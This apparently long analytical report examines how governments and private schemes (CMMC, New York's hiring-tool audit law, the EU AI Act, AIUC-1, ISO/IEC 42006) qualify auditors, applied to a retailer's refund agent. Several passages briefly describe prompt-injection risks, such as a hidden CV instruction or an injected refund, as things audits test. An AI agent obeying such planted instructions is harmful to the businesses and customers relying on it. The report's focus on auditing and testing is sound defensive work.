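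The Cyber AB has an obvious interest in defending outside audits, but some of its evidence reflects badly on its own staff. It had to meet the same 110 requirements, and it admits that its self-assessments were less rigorous than the practice audit and government assessment that followed. It explains that internal IT staff are reluctant to report faults that their managers may take as poor performance.

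Some large contractors want proof of certification from their suppliers whatever the government decides. In April 2026 L3Harris Missile Solutions asked suppliers that handle sensitive information to send this proof by July 30. A survey by the assessment firm Redspin found that most respondents were working towards Level 2 certification or already had it, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*. Redspin sells these audits, so its respondents may be keener on certification than the average contractor.

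The suspension may still reduce the future supply of auditors. About 80% of the assessment firms are small businesses. They paid to secure their own systems, trained staff and waited through three years of federal rulemaking for the programme to start. The Cyber AB warns that they could not survive another long wait. Firms that lose money on one mandate will be slower to hire for the next, which is a problem for any government that later wants to require audits of AI agents.

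CMMC would also need changes before it could serve as a model for auditing agents. A certified company that makes a significant change to its network has to pay for another complete assessment. The Cyber AB says this discourages companies from improving their systems, and it wants assessors to be able to check only what has changed. The present rule would be nearly unworkable for an online retailer that revises its refund agent every month. CMMC has some of the strictest entry rules in security auditing, but it does not yet use attack tests, the most important method for auditing agents. The Cyber AB proposes adding them.

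Changes to the standard take time to reach auditors. The US standards agency published a new version of the 110 requirements in May 2024, but CMMC still uses the old one. The bodies responsible for training told GAO that updating courses and exams could take up to a year after the department settles new rules.

### New York City: anyone independent may audit

New York City took the opposite approach to auditors' qualifications. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, applies to automated tools that score, classify or recommend candidates for jobs or promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

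The city's rules define an independent auditor as a person or group capable of objective and impartial judgement. They exclude anyone who has helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, who works for the employer or the vendor during the audit, or who has a significant financial interest in either. They do not require an exam, licence, accreditation or minimum experience. The employer or vendor can still choose the auditor and pay for the audit.

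The audit is mostly arithmetic. Suppose a tool recommends 40 of every 100 male applicants and 30 of every 100 female applicants. The auditor divides the lower rate by the higher one and reports an "impact ratio" of 0.75 for women. The auditor repeats this for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of sex and race. If the tool gives scores instead of recommendations, the auditor compares how often each group scores above the median. The law sets no passing mark, so an employer can publish a poor ratio and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

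This calculation can reveal a real problem, but it covers very little of what could go wrong with a hiring agent. For example, an applicant might hide an instruction in a CV telling the agent to recommend them. If men and women do this equally often, the impact ratio may hardly change. The auditor also doesn't have to check whether the agent can read confidential personnel files or whether its scores relate to job performance.

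Few audits were public. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search 391 employers' websites for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers, under 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used automated tools, and others may have decided that their tool fell outside the rules, which apply only if the tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor, or can overrule a human's conclusion. Outsiders cannot see how an employer makes decisions, so they cannot distinguish an exempt company from one that is ignoring the law. The term "null compliance" refers to this ambiguity.

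Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) found similar problems when they interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved with the law for *Auditing Work*. Auditors had trouble getting the data they needed from employers and vendors. The interviewees disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor, and people calling themselves auditors were playing four different roles. The researchers concluded that the law had not created an effective auditing regime, partly because the city had left central definitions to the companies and auditors.

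The city did little to make up for this through enforcement. In a December 2025 audit, *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, the New York State Comptroller re-examined 32 companies that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed, and found at least 17 possible cases of non-compliance where the department had found one. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's help line with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the right department. The department had received only two complaints in two years, which officials could easily have mistaken for evidence of compliance.

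The 17 violations are only possible ones, but both groups of reviewers looked at the same companies, so the gap suggests that the city's inspectors lacked the skill or time to check the audits. A regulator that lets anyone audit needs good inspectors of its own, because nobody else screens out poor work.

### The EU: assessors without a standard

The EU's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in hiring, credit scoring, education, policing and critical infrastructure, as well as AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. The supplier must show that the system meets these requirements, including those for risk management, data, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity.

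For most of the high-risk uses listed in the EU AI Act, the supplier checks its own system and needs no outside audit. A company that sells a hiring agent needs an independent bias audit in New York City, but can declare for itself that the agent complies with the AI Act. A customer-service agent that issues refunds would not normally count as high-risk.

Outside assessment is the job of "notified bodies", private organisations that a national authority has checked for independence and competence and then reported to the European Commission. They have two main kinds of work under the Act:

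- **Products under existing safety laws.** If a medical device or a machine already needs a notified body's approval, that body also examines its AI.
- **Biometric systems.** These include remote facial recognition and emotion recognition. A supplier that fully follows an official European standard may assess itself. If there is no such standard, or the supplier does not follow it in full, it needs an outside assessment.

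When a standard is missing, the rule for biometric systems means that more suppliers need an assessor, but the assessor has no agreed list of tests to apply. Two competent bodies could reach different verdicts on the same system, and a supplier would have little idea what to prepare.

In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards organisations to write the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The first draft to go out for public comment covered quality management and was released in October 2025, less than a year before the main high-risk duties were due to begin.

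The supply of assessors was no further along. Member states were supposed to have their authorities in place by August 2025, but many were late. By the end of that year, no notified bodies, as the AI Act calls its assessors, appear to have been designated. Testing firms had little reason to hurry, since applying takes money and staff, and they could not yet know exactly what they would be assessing.

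The EU had already faced a similar shortage with medical devices. Its stricter device law took effect in 2021 and required every notified body to qualify again. Fewer than 40 had done so by early 2023, and manufacturers faced long queues for new certificates. Because patients could have lost access to devices already in use, the EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for others.

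In November 2025 the Commission also proposed delaying the AI Act's high-risk duties, citing the late standards as a main reason. It first suggested that the duties start once the standards were ready, with a final deadline in case they were not finished. Legislators chose fixed dates instead. Duties for the listed uses, such as hiring and credit, moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products moved from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) in The National Law Review, the amendment came into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the first of these duties would have applied.

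The standards were only part of the reason for the delay. Industry had also lobbied for more time, and the Commission was trying to cut regulation generally. But the standards made the original date hard to defend. The postponement also covers the many suppliers who will assess themselves, because they need to know what to test as much as an outside assessor does.

### Choosing between a queue and a thin audit

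The three cases suggest that governments have to choose which problem to accept when they mandate audits. The Pentagon's strict entry rules gave it auditors it had good reason to trust, but they also led to a queue for audits. New York had no visible shortage of auditors because almost anyone independent could do the work, but the audits covered little and few employers published them. The EU had not settled what its assessors should test, and it ended up postponing the duty itself.

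Entry rules for auditors are only part of the explanation. Licensing bias auditors would not have made New York's audits much deeper, because the law requires only a set of ratios. Better auditors also would not have helped with employers who decided they were exempt. In CMMC, the number of companies covered mattered at least as much as how hard it was to qualify as an assessor. The same 1,100 assessors could have coped well with a first group of 5,000 contractors. Illinois will cover a much smaller group when its law begins to require audits of large frontier AI developers in 2028.

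A mandate for AI agents would probably work better if it started with a few thousand of the riskiest ones, such as agents that can move large sums of money, and expanded as auditors qualified. Regulators could drop entry requirements that add months without adding skill, as The Cyber AB says of its background checks, and keep a practical test of whether an auditor can find planted faults. The standard would have to come first, with enough time for training providers to teach it. Judging by CMMC and the AI Act, regulators would need to allow several years between deciding to require audits and making them compulsory. Agents will change a great deal in that time, so the standard would need regular revisions, and auditors would need more training after each one.

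## AIUC-1: a certificate for AI agents

Governments have taken years to put security and AI audits in place, but a private standard for agents appeared much faster. In July 2025 the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1, a standard for the security, safety and reliability of AI agents. The first outside auditor joined the scheme in February 2026. AIUC-1 is voluntary, and companies mostly seek the certificate to reassure large customers. AIUC also sells insurance against harm that agents cause.

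### Who wrote AIUC-1 and what it covers

AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, was the first product and sales hire at the AI company Anthropic. His co-founder Rajiv Dattani led insurance work at the consultancy McKinsey and was chief operating officer of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. The third founder, Brandon Wang, had already started a consumer underwriting business. They raised $15 million in their first funding round, as Goldman (2025) reported in the Fortune article *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*

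AIUC wrote the standard with help from the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government. There is also a consortium of corporate security chiefs, which had more than 60 members in February, when Schellman (2026), the first audit firm in the scheme, announced its role. It had more than 250 by August, according to KPMG (2026). But AIUC owns the standard. arc42's *AIUC-1*, an entry on a reference site about software quality, warns that the standard is the commercial initiative of a single small company.

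AIUC-1 has six areas. The examples below apply them to the online retailer's refund agent. They draw on *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, which makes a certified customer-service agent.

| Area | What the retailer would have to guard against |
|---|---|
| Data and privacy | The agent shows one customer another customer's address |
| Security | A prompt injection makes the agent issue a refund |
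| Safety | The agent insults a customer or gives harmful advice |
| Reliability | The agent invents a refund policy or calls the wrong tool |
| Accountability | Nobody owns the agent, keeps its logs or has a plan for when it fails |
| Society | Someone uses the agent to plan a cyberattack or make a biological weapon |

*axigetik*, a 2026 listing by the consultancy Cabahu on Amazon's online marketplace, counts 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls. LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists 49 items for the January 2026 version. Aguardic's *AIUC-1 Has 51 Requirements. Here's Which Ones You Can Actually Automate* (2026) reports that AIUC merged two requirements in a revision early in the year, which may explain the difference. Since half of the controls are optional, two certified agents may have quite different protections.

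AIUC revises the standard every quarter. *AIUC-1*, a May 2026 wiki page on ai-era.pages.dev, reports that the first revision of the year changed 26 requirements, about half the total. The second focused on agents' permissions, third-party risks, and the security of MCP, a common protocol for connecting agents to tools. CMMC, by contrast, still uses security requirements that the US standards agency replaced in 2024. Frequent revisions help AIUC keep up with new attacks, but auditors have to relearn part of the standard every few months. A buyer comparing two certificates also has to check which version each was issued under.

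### Taking the refund agent through certification

The retailer first decides what to certify. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", as the security executive Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, so the retailer also chooses which tools, data and uses to include. Joe Sigman, a manager at Schellman, suggests that companies with several agents usually begin with the riskiest, such as those that act with the most autonomy or handle the most sensitive data. But the retailer could submit only the part of its agent that answers questions about delivery times and leave out the payment tool, in which case the certificate would be accurate but almost useless to anyone worried about refunds.

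Next, AIUC's staff look for gaps in the retailer's policies and safeguards and help close them, according to *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026). If the $100 limit exists only in the agent's instructions, the retailer should move it into the payment system at this stage.

The auditor collects evidence of how the company runs the agent. The accounting firm Sensiba describes AIUC-1 as the only agent certification that requires an accredited auditor to review production code, configuration and logs. From these, the auditor should be able to tell whether the payment system rejects an unapproved $101 refund and who can change the limit. The evidence also includes legal documents, such as the retailer's data policies and its agreement with the model's supplier.

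AIUC runs the adversarial tests itself, trying to make the agent leak data, invent policies, misuse its tools or obey hidden instructions. The number of tests varies. AIUC ran more than 900 on KPMG's agent, while the automation software company UiPath said its certification covered more than 2,000 risk scenarios.

Running many tests is a good way to expose a general weakness. An agent that fails one attempt in fifty, whatever the trick, would fail about 18 of 900 tests. But if AIUC tries each trick once, it will usually miss a particular trick that works only occasionally, so a buyer needs to know how often AIUC repeated each test as well as how many tests it ran.

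Once the retailer has fixed the faults, the auditor compares all the evidence with the standard and writes the final report. Sensiba's *AIUC-1 Certification Services* explains that the auditor then sends the report to AIUC, which issues the certificate. According to Fin, AIUC gives a typical timeline of four to eight weeks in one place and five to ten weeks in another.

The certificate is valid for 12 months, as long as the agent undergoes technical tests at least every three months. This suits agents much better than a yearly report. If the retailer changes its agent every month, a quarterly retest will usually come after two or three changes, and an annual one after about twelve. But the auditor reviews operational controls only once a year. In the second month, the retailer's staff could start approving every large refund without reading it, and a retest of the agent's behaviour would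 probably not reveal this.

Many retailers will buy an agent instead of building one, and the vendor will hold the certificate. Certification usually covers only specific products. It is also unlikely to cover what the retailer adds, such as refund rules and a connection to its payment system. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly retest.

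### From one auditor to at least six

Schellman was the only accredited auditor for at least the first few months of 2026. Others then joined quite quickly.

| Date | Firm | Status |
|---|---|---|
| February 3, 2026 | Schellman | First authorised auditor |
| May 2026 | LRQA | In a pilot, not yet accredited |
| May 13, 2026 | Coalfire | Provisional accreditation announced |
| Later in 2026 | Sensiba | Provisional accreditation announced |
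| Later in 2026 | BDO, Grant Thornton, Mastermind | Named by Sensiba as part of the auditor network |
| November 4, 2026 | Sensiba | Full accreditation announced |
| Undated | BSI | Offers the audit of operational controls |

The scheme therefore went from one audit firm to at least six in about nine months, or seven with BSI, the British standards body. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes BSI's role as auditing a company's governance, policies and processes. The firms in the table already had relevant experience. Coalfire (2026) already offered AI security testing, and Schellman and Sensiba already audited companies against ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation.

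AIUC accredits the auditors itself. A firm has provisional accreditation while it undergoes a "witness audit", in which an observer normally watches it carry out a real audit. It gains full accreditation when it completes that audit to the required standard, as Sensiba (2026) did in November. Auditors must also be impartial. According to Cabahu, a firm may not audit a client it has helped to prepare.

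A witness audit is a sensible requirement because it tests whether a firm can do the work. AIUC-1's demands on individual auditors are less clear. CMMC sets strict entry rules for its assessors, while the announcements by Schellman, Coalfire and Sensiba mention no exam or minimum experience for staff. This has helped AIUC-1 add firms quickly, but a buyer cannot tell from a firm's accreditation who will read the agent's code or whether they will understand it.

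At least nine companies had announced a certificate, or appeared in other companies' announcements, by mid-November 2026. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, was the first, and UiPath followed in March. Fieldguide's audit and advisory agents were certified in May after an audit by Schellman, as Bramwell (2026) reported in *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification*. In August KPMG became the first of the four largest accounting firms to have an agent certified, and its announcement also named Fin, the legal AI company Harvey, and the coding tools Cursor and Lovable. On November 18, Bramwell (2026) reported in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* that the financial software company BlackLine had also been certified.

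The full number is higher, because KPMG also mentioned certified companies without naming them. Even so, six or seven audit firms for what may be a few dozen clients does not look like a shortage. CMMC had far more firms and still had a long queue, because the government required tens of thousands of companies to get an audit. AIUC-1 is voluntary, so for now its growth probably depends more on how many buyers ask for the certificate than on how many auditors are available.

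If demand grows quickly, AIUC could be the first bottleneck. Its auditors can share the evidence work, but AIUC runs the technical tests for every client. At one round per quarter, a thousand certified agents would need about 4,000 rounds of testing a year. Much of this is automated, but people still have to write new attacks, set up each client's test environment and decide whether an ambiguous answer counts as a failure. A start-up may struggle to hire enough people who can do that well.

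### Joining AIUC-1 to SOC 2

In October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering for AI agents. It combines a SOC 2 report with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). Bramwell reports that the partners call the offering the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. The AICPA is running the project separately from its revision of the SOC 2 criteria.

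AIUC designed AIUC-1 to avoid repeating SOC 2, so it concentrates on problems such as invented answers and unsafe tool calls. For the retailer, SOC 2 could cover staff accounts, backups and software changes, while AIUC-1 could cover the refund agent. One firm could do both audits in a single visit and use some of the same records for each.

This could add a lot of auditors. Accounting firms that do SOC 2 work already have clients with agents, and they know how to sample approvals and check who has access to what. They would need training in the AIUC-1 requirements but would not have to build a business from scratch. The AICPA can also reach far more accounting firms than a start-up could recruit one by one.

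More accountants would not add much capacity for attack testing, however, so doubling the number of accounting firms will not double the number of certificates if AIUC continues to run every test. AIUC could also let qualified audit firms run the tests. The first candidates are two firms in its own network: Schellman, which already sells AI red teaming, and Coalfire, which sells AI model testing.

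A link to SOC 2 also creates a risk that accountants who produce template SOC 2 reports might do the same for AIUC-1. The AICPA's peer reviewers, who already look for copied SOC 2 work, would need to examine AIUC-1 files too and know enough about agents to recognise a shallow audit.

### The objection that AIUC has too many jobs

AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes possible. Zeltser considers this chain of incentives the most serious problem with AIUC-1. He cites Zack Korman, another critic, who argues that the arrangement creates a conflict of interest at every step. If AIUC tests strictly, it could lose both a certification client and an insurance customer.

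Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies that issued debt paid the agencies that rated it, and ratings became inflated. He also objects that vendors choose both the scope of the audit and the auditor. Auditors compete for repeat business, so a vendor can favour one that asks fewer questions. He adds that documents alone can satisfy some of the safety and society controls that call for judgement.

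The conflict looks worse in Sigman's account of the process, in which AIUC helps a client close its gaps and then tests the result. Accredited auditors are not allowed to prepare the clients they audit, because people are poor judges of their own work. If AIUC's staff help the retailer design a defence against prompt injection, they might not think of the attacks it fails to stop.

Some of AIUC's other relationships are close too. ElevenLabs contributed to the standard and was the first company to get a certificate. AIUC's consortium gained KPMG as a member when KPMG announced its own certificate, and Dattani spoke of "a broader assurance relationship" between the two companies. None of this is improper in itself, since standards bodies often rely on the industries they cover for expertise, but most of them do not also issue the certificates.

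No outside body appears to check AIUC's judgement of its auditors either. An audit firm that publicly criticised AIUC's tests would be criticising the company that controls its accreditation. Buyers can easily miss that AIUC controls accreditation. The ai-era.pages.dev wiki describes Schellman as an AIUC-1 auditor accredited by ANAB, the American accreditation board, but in its own announcement Schellman claims ANAB accreditation only for ISO 42001.

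AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives AIUC the opposite incentive. If AIUC certifies and insures a bad agent, AIUC loses money when the agent causes harm. Rating agencies generally did not have to cover the losses on bonds they had rated too highly. Kvist also argues that insurance gives vendors a reason to reduce risk, since an agent that passes the audit could get better terms. He cites American insurers, who helped create safety testing for electrical appliances and cars.

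The auditing firm Schellman says it collects evidence independently of AIUC's technical evaluation. Danny Manimbo, who leads its AI practice, praises the standard because its technical testing checks whether an agent's safeguards work. Sensiba, another auditor, similarly says that suppliers cannot answer the questions companies now ask about AI with policies alone. Both firms earn money from these audits, but they are right that attacking an agent gives better evidence than reading a policy document.

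The insurance argument is reasonable, but it applies only to certified agents that AIUC also insures, and only to the extent that AIUC bears the losses itself instead of passing them to other insurers. Insuring agents also gives AIUC a stronger reason to measure risk accurately than to refuse certificates. If the tests show that the refund agent is somewhat easy to trick, an insurer can charge the retailer more or exclude that kind of loss, and make a profit either way. A customer who sees only the certificate won't know about the higher price.

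Insurance losses also come later than fees, and insurers have few past claims against agents to learn from. A young company under pressure to grow could certify too many weak agents before claims revealed its mistake. The argument doesn't apply to the auditors, who have no stake in the insurance and whose clients still choose and pay them.

Kvist's own comparison with cars supports the critics to some extent. "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing, it's independent bodies," he told Fortune. Many competing insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the best-known American insurers' laboratory, which usually buys its test cars from dealers. Carmakers do not choose which parts of the car it examines. In AIUC-1, the vendor defines the scope, and a single insurance business owns the test.

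Zeltser still advises buyers to treat an AIUC-1 report as useful evidence, and he does not accuse AIUC or its auditors of certifying an unsafe agent. His advice seems right, because someone outside the vendor has attacked the agent and has to do so again every quarter, which is more than a SOC 2 report normally offers. The objection matters more as the certificate gains influence. A security team can read the full report and ask about its scope, but a government that made AIUC-1 a condition of its contracts would give one company control over the rules, the tests and the auditors.

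AIUC could fix much of this without leaving the insurance business. It could stop preparing the clients it tests and ask ANAB or a similar body to accredit its auditors. It could also publish how many agents fail the first round of tests and how many lose their certificates after a retest, so outsiders could judge how strict it is.

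## Qualifying the auditors: ISO/IEC 42006, ISACA's AAIA and the UK's planned profession

AIUC writes its standard, runs the tests and accredits its own auditors. The international certification system splits these jobs between separate organisations. In July 2025 it added rules for the firms that audit how companies manage AI. Professional bodies have also begun to offer AI exams to individual auditors, and the UK government hopes to turn AI assurance into a recognised profession.

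### From the accreditor to the certified company

This system centres on the standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. If the online retailer wants a certificate, it hires a certification body, such as BSI, to audit it. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS or ANAB, has already accredited the certification body and rechecks it regularly. Accreditation bodies also review one another, so a customer in Canada can rely on a certificate from a British firm. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) coordinated those reviews until it closed on January 1, 2026, and Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated has replaced it.

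The retailer still chooses and pays its auditor. But a certification body that passes everyone risks losing its accreditation, and the organisation that would withdraw it does no business with the retailer. AIUC-1 appears to have no equivalent check on its auditors.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a "management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews a company uses to run its AI. An annex to the standard lists 38 controls in nine areas, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, and the company states which ones it uses in a "statement of applicability". At the retailer, the auditor would check that someone had assessed the risk of wrongful refunds, that the company had chosen a control such as the $100 limit, and that a named manager reviewed incidents. The auditor would not normally try to trick the agent, so the certificate is not evidence of how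 the agent behaves.

The rules for certification bodies make the same distinction. Every certificate must state that it does not authorise labelling products, processes or services, so a vendor may not use the certificate to label its agent.

A certificate normally lasts three years. The certification body audits the company in two stages at the start, returns for a shorter "surveillance" audit in each of the next two years, and does a full audit again in the third. Between audits, the company has to report major changes to its management system. Giving the refund agent a new tool might not count as a major change, even if it doubled the amount a thief could steal.

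### What ISO/IEC 42006 requires of auditors

ISO/IEC 42001 tells companies what to do, and ISO/IEC 42006 tells certification bodies how to audit them. ISO (2025) explains that the newer standard adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. India's accreditation board reproduces many of these requirements in a checklist for applicants, NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). Each auditor needs:

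- a university education or equivalent professional training;
- at least four years of full-time work in IT or data protection, and at least one year related to AI systems;
- at least 24 hours of training that includes audits of AI management systems;
- supervised experience from the past five years, amounting to ten audit days or three management system audits.

The AI requirements are fairly light. Someone who has audited information security for years could qualify with one year of work related to AI and a three-day course. That makes it easier to find auditors, and it is probably enough for checking whether a company assesses its risks and acts on the results, but it would not prepare many people to attack an agent.

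The standard also requires a lead auditor to have actively participated in all stages of at least three management system audits, under a supervisor who has already done three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Because hardly anyone has done three audits against a new standard, ISO allows a transition period of up to two years after the year of publication, which runs to the end of 2027. Until then, three audits against ISO/IEC 27001, the much older information security standard, count instead. CMMC could have used a similar rule to get its first assessors working sooner. The drawback is that some of the first people to lead AI audits and train the next group will have learned to audit on conventional IT.

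All the auditors on a team need some knowledge of AI, but they can divide up the technical knowledge of the activity they are auditing. Together they must understand machine learning, software development, bias, data quality and the relevant law. They must also be able to trace an incident that seriously harmed someone back to the part of the management system that failed. If the refund agent had leaked customers' addresses, for example, the team should be able to tell whether the retailer had missed the risk in its assessment or had identified it and done nothing.

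The competence requirements do not include red teaming. A certification body could bring in a red teamer as a technical expert to advise the audit team, but the expert must work alongside an auditor and may not act as one. Certification bodies may hire individual auditors on contract but may not outsource ISO/IEC 42001 audits to another firm, so a body that is short of staff can't pass the work to a specialist AI testing company.

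ISO/IEC 42006 has stricter independence rules than AIUC-1. A certification body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, and it may not carry out their internal audits under another name. It may point out a weakness during the audit but not recommend a particular solution. AIUC helps clients close gaps before it tests them.

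ISO/IEC 42006 also addresses two problems from the earlier cases. The first is a client that withholds evidence. Before the audit, the client must say whether any records, source code or raw data are off limits. If the certification body can't do a proper audit without them, the audit must wait until the client grants access. The second is a scope that leaves out the dangerous parts. The certification body must ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, so the retailer would struggle to get a certificate that ignored the payment tool.

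### How long an audit lasts

Certification bodies can't simply offer the shortest audit to win business, because a binding annex to ISO/IEC 42006 sets out how to calculate audit time. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits* gives figures that it attributes to the standard. They depend on how many people work on AI and on the company's role. An AI "producer" designs and builds AI products, while a "user" only uses them. These are some of the figures, in auditor days:

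| People in AI-related work | AI user | AI producer | Several roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 3.5 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 16–25 | 4.5 | 7 | 9.5 |
| 46–65 | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| 126–175 | 9 | 13 | 17.5 |

If the retailer has 20 people working on AI, its audit would take 4.5 auditor days if it is only a user, or 9.5 if it has several roles. Two auditors could finish in about a week at most. That includes writing the report, so they would have little time to examine any single agent.

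A minimum audit time based on headcount protects against some of the worst shortcuts, such as the SOC 2 reports that vendors promise within hours. But it works badly for agents, because a retailer with 20 AI staff and one agent starts from the same minimum as one with 20 AI staff and 200 agents. If the second retailer automates half of its AI team's work, the minimum falls even though there is more to check. The certification body must also consider complexity and risk, and can add days for them, but price competition gives it a reason to add as few as it can defend.

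Companies can combine an AI audit with one for another standard, such as ISO/IEC 27001, as long as the AI audit meets all its requirements. That should avoid repeating some work on access rights and staff training, and the same auditors may be qualified for both.

### Accredited firms are still few

The Standards Council of Canada, the country's national accreditor, used the draft of ISO/IEC 42006 to accredit its first certification body. By September 2025 it had begun moving that body to the published standard, and other applicants were waiting (IAF, 2025). Working from a draft is riskier, but Canada limited the risk by starting with one firm.

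In Britain, UKAS was still running a pilot in September 2025. Two months later BSI became the first body it accredited for ISO/IEC 42001, according to ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA to deliver certification* (2025). BSI also held accreditation from RvA, the Dutch accreditor. BSI (2026) announced ANAB's approval in March and described itself as the first body with all three. LRQA, another large British certification firm, has since gained UKAS accreditation.

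These announcements show steady growth from a very small base, but capacity has grown less than they suggest. BSI's three accreditations let it sell recognised certificates in more countries without adding auditors. Supply depends on how many qualified people each body employs, a number that certification bodies rarely publish.

### Four exams for individuals

Accreditation covers firms, so a buyer may still want to know about the person who turns up. Four credentials are the most obvious candidates:

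| Credential | Who can take it | Exam | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA), ISACA, 2025 | People with an audit or accounting qualification such as CISA, CIA or CPA | 90 multiple-choice questions | AI governance and risk, AI operations, audit techniques |
| Advanced in AI Security Management (AAISM), ISACA, 2025 | People with the security qualifications CISM or CISSP | 90 multiple-choice questions | Security programmes, AI risk, technical controls |
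| Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP), IAPP, 2024 | Anyone | 100 multiple-choice questions | Laws and standards, governing how companies build and use AI |
| Trusted AI Safety Expert (TAISE), Cloud Security Alliance, 2025 | Anyone | Online exam after a self-paced course | AI safety, security and governance |

The AAIA is the closest thing to a qualification for AI auditors. CISA, ISACA's main certificate for IT auditors, normally requires five years of experience, so someone who adds the AAIA has usually done audits. Nearly half of the AAIA exam covers AI operations, including data, system changes, testing methods and threats, and about a fifth covers audit tools and techniques. Someone who passes should know what a prompt injection is and why an AI agent that handles refunds needs repeated tests.

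The AAISM is better suited to the retailer's own security manager, and the AIGP to whoever writes its AI policy. The AIGP comes from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, and its exam reflects that background. Either certification could help an auditor with scope, permissions or the law.

None of the four exams requires a candidate to break into a working agent, so passing them would not show that someone can test one. Conventional security has had a hands-on exam for years. Candidates for the Offensive Security Certified Professional certificate get almost 24 hours to attack a set of live machines, then write a report on how they did it. An equivalent for agents could give each candidate a copy of an agent that handles refunds, with several planted faults. The exam would have to change often, because people would share the answers and old tricks would work less well on newer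 models.

Such an exam would cost more to run than a multiple-choice test, and far fewer people would pass. The AAIA can grow quickly because well over 100,000 people already hold CISA. The number of people with any of these credentials is therefore a poor guide to how many can test an agent, though a better one to how many can handle the audit checks that resemble ordinary IT auditing.

Smaller organisations, including BABL AI and ForHumanity, also train and certify AI auditors. Buyers have little information for comparing these schemes. The UK government found in 2025 that existing certificates in AI assurance were of uncertain quality, and that no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of them.

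Accreditors have a standard for bodies that certify people, ISO/IEC 17024. ISO revised it in March 2026, and the American accreditor IAS (2026) based its transition policy on a 36-month period. Accreditation under this standard would give employers more confidence that an exam was fair and consistently marked, but it would not add a practical test to a written exam.

### What the skills surveys measured

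Surveys show a widespread shortage of AI skills, but they are easy to misread as evidence about auditors. For its 2025 *Cybersecurity Workforce Study*, ISC2, which runs the CISSP certification, surveyed about 16,000 people in cybersecurity on the skills their teams needed. AI came first, at 41%, followed by cloud security at 36%. The same year, ISACA polled about 3,000 people in IT audit, security, privacy, governance and risk, and 89% said they would need more AI training within two years to keep their job or advance.

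*AI industry needs to 'professionalise', says deputy president of Britain's chartered institute* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports a newer survey by BCS, the British professional body for IT. In it, 35% of members called AI the single biggest skills gap, and seven in ten put it in their top three. Four in five wanted recognised training or certification in AI ethics. The members range from students to senior executives, and they named skills as different as building agents and having the judgement to question an AI system's output.

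All three organisations sell training or certificates, so they benefit from reports of a shortage. Their findings are still believable, because the surveys asked different groups different questions and got similar results. But someone who says their team needs AI skills may mean that nobody knows how to use a coding assistant. The surveys don't measure how many people can audit an agent, or how many vacancies there are for them. They are better evidence of competition for staff. An auditor who learns to attack agents will have plenty of offers from banks and software companies as well as audit firms.

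There is also no established way to learn the work. In *Where will AI assurance skills come from?*, by the accountants' institute ICAEW, one practitioner said that no university course existed and that people had to teach themselves. UK government research with the Alan Turing Institute found that assurance firms mostly train AI auditors in-house, because outside courses are expensive and of little practical use. That favours large firms, which can afford to have a trainee spend months beside an experienced auditor. A small firm that does the same may lose the trainee to a bigger one.

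### What practitioners want from a profession

In *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) asked 15 people who work in AI assurance, model evaluation, standards or training what a profession should look like. Two research and advocacy organisations, the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain and the Center for Democracy and Technology in the United States, jointly ran the study. Fifteen interviews can't show how common a view is, but these people knew the work well and could explain their worries in detail.

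Nearly all the interviewees wanted some form of certification or accreditation. They expected it to help good auditors sell their services and to keep out people who lacked the skills. They agreed that auditors need technical, legal and risk management knowledge, and that few individuals would have all three in depth. Most therefore preferred teams of specialists, as ISO/IEC 42006 does. They generally thought that a government or national accreditor should back any certificate, but they disagreed about who should run the scheme, and many proposed their own organisation.

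Some of them doubted the value of certificates, because a client who can't judge an auditor can't judge the auditor's certificate either. One, who had a stake in certification, admitted that some certificates "just look nice" while others imply real ability, and that it was hard to know which. Experienced people may see no reason to take an exam, and if they don't take it, the certificate could mark its holders as beginners.

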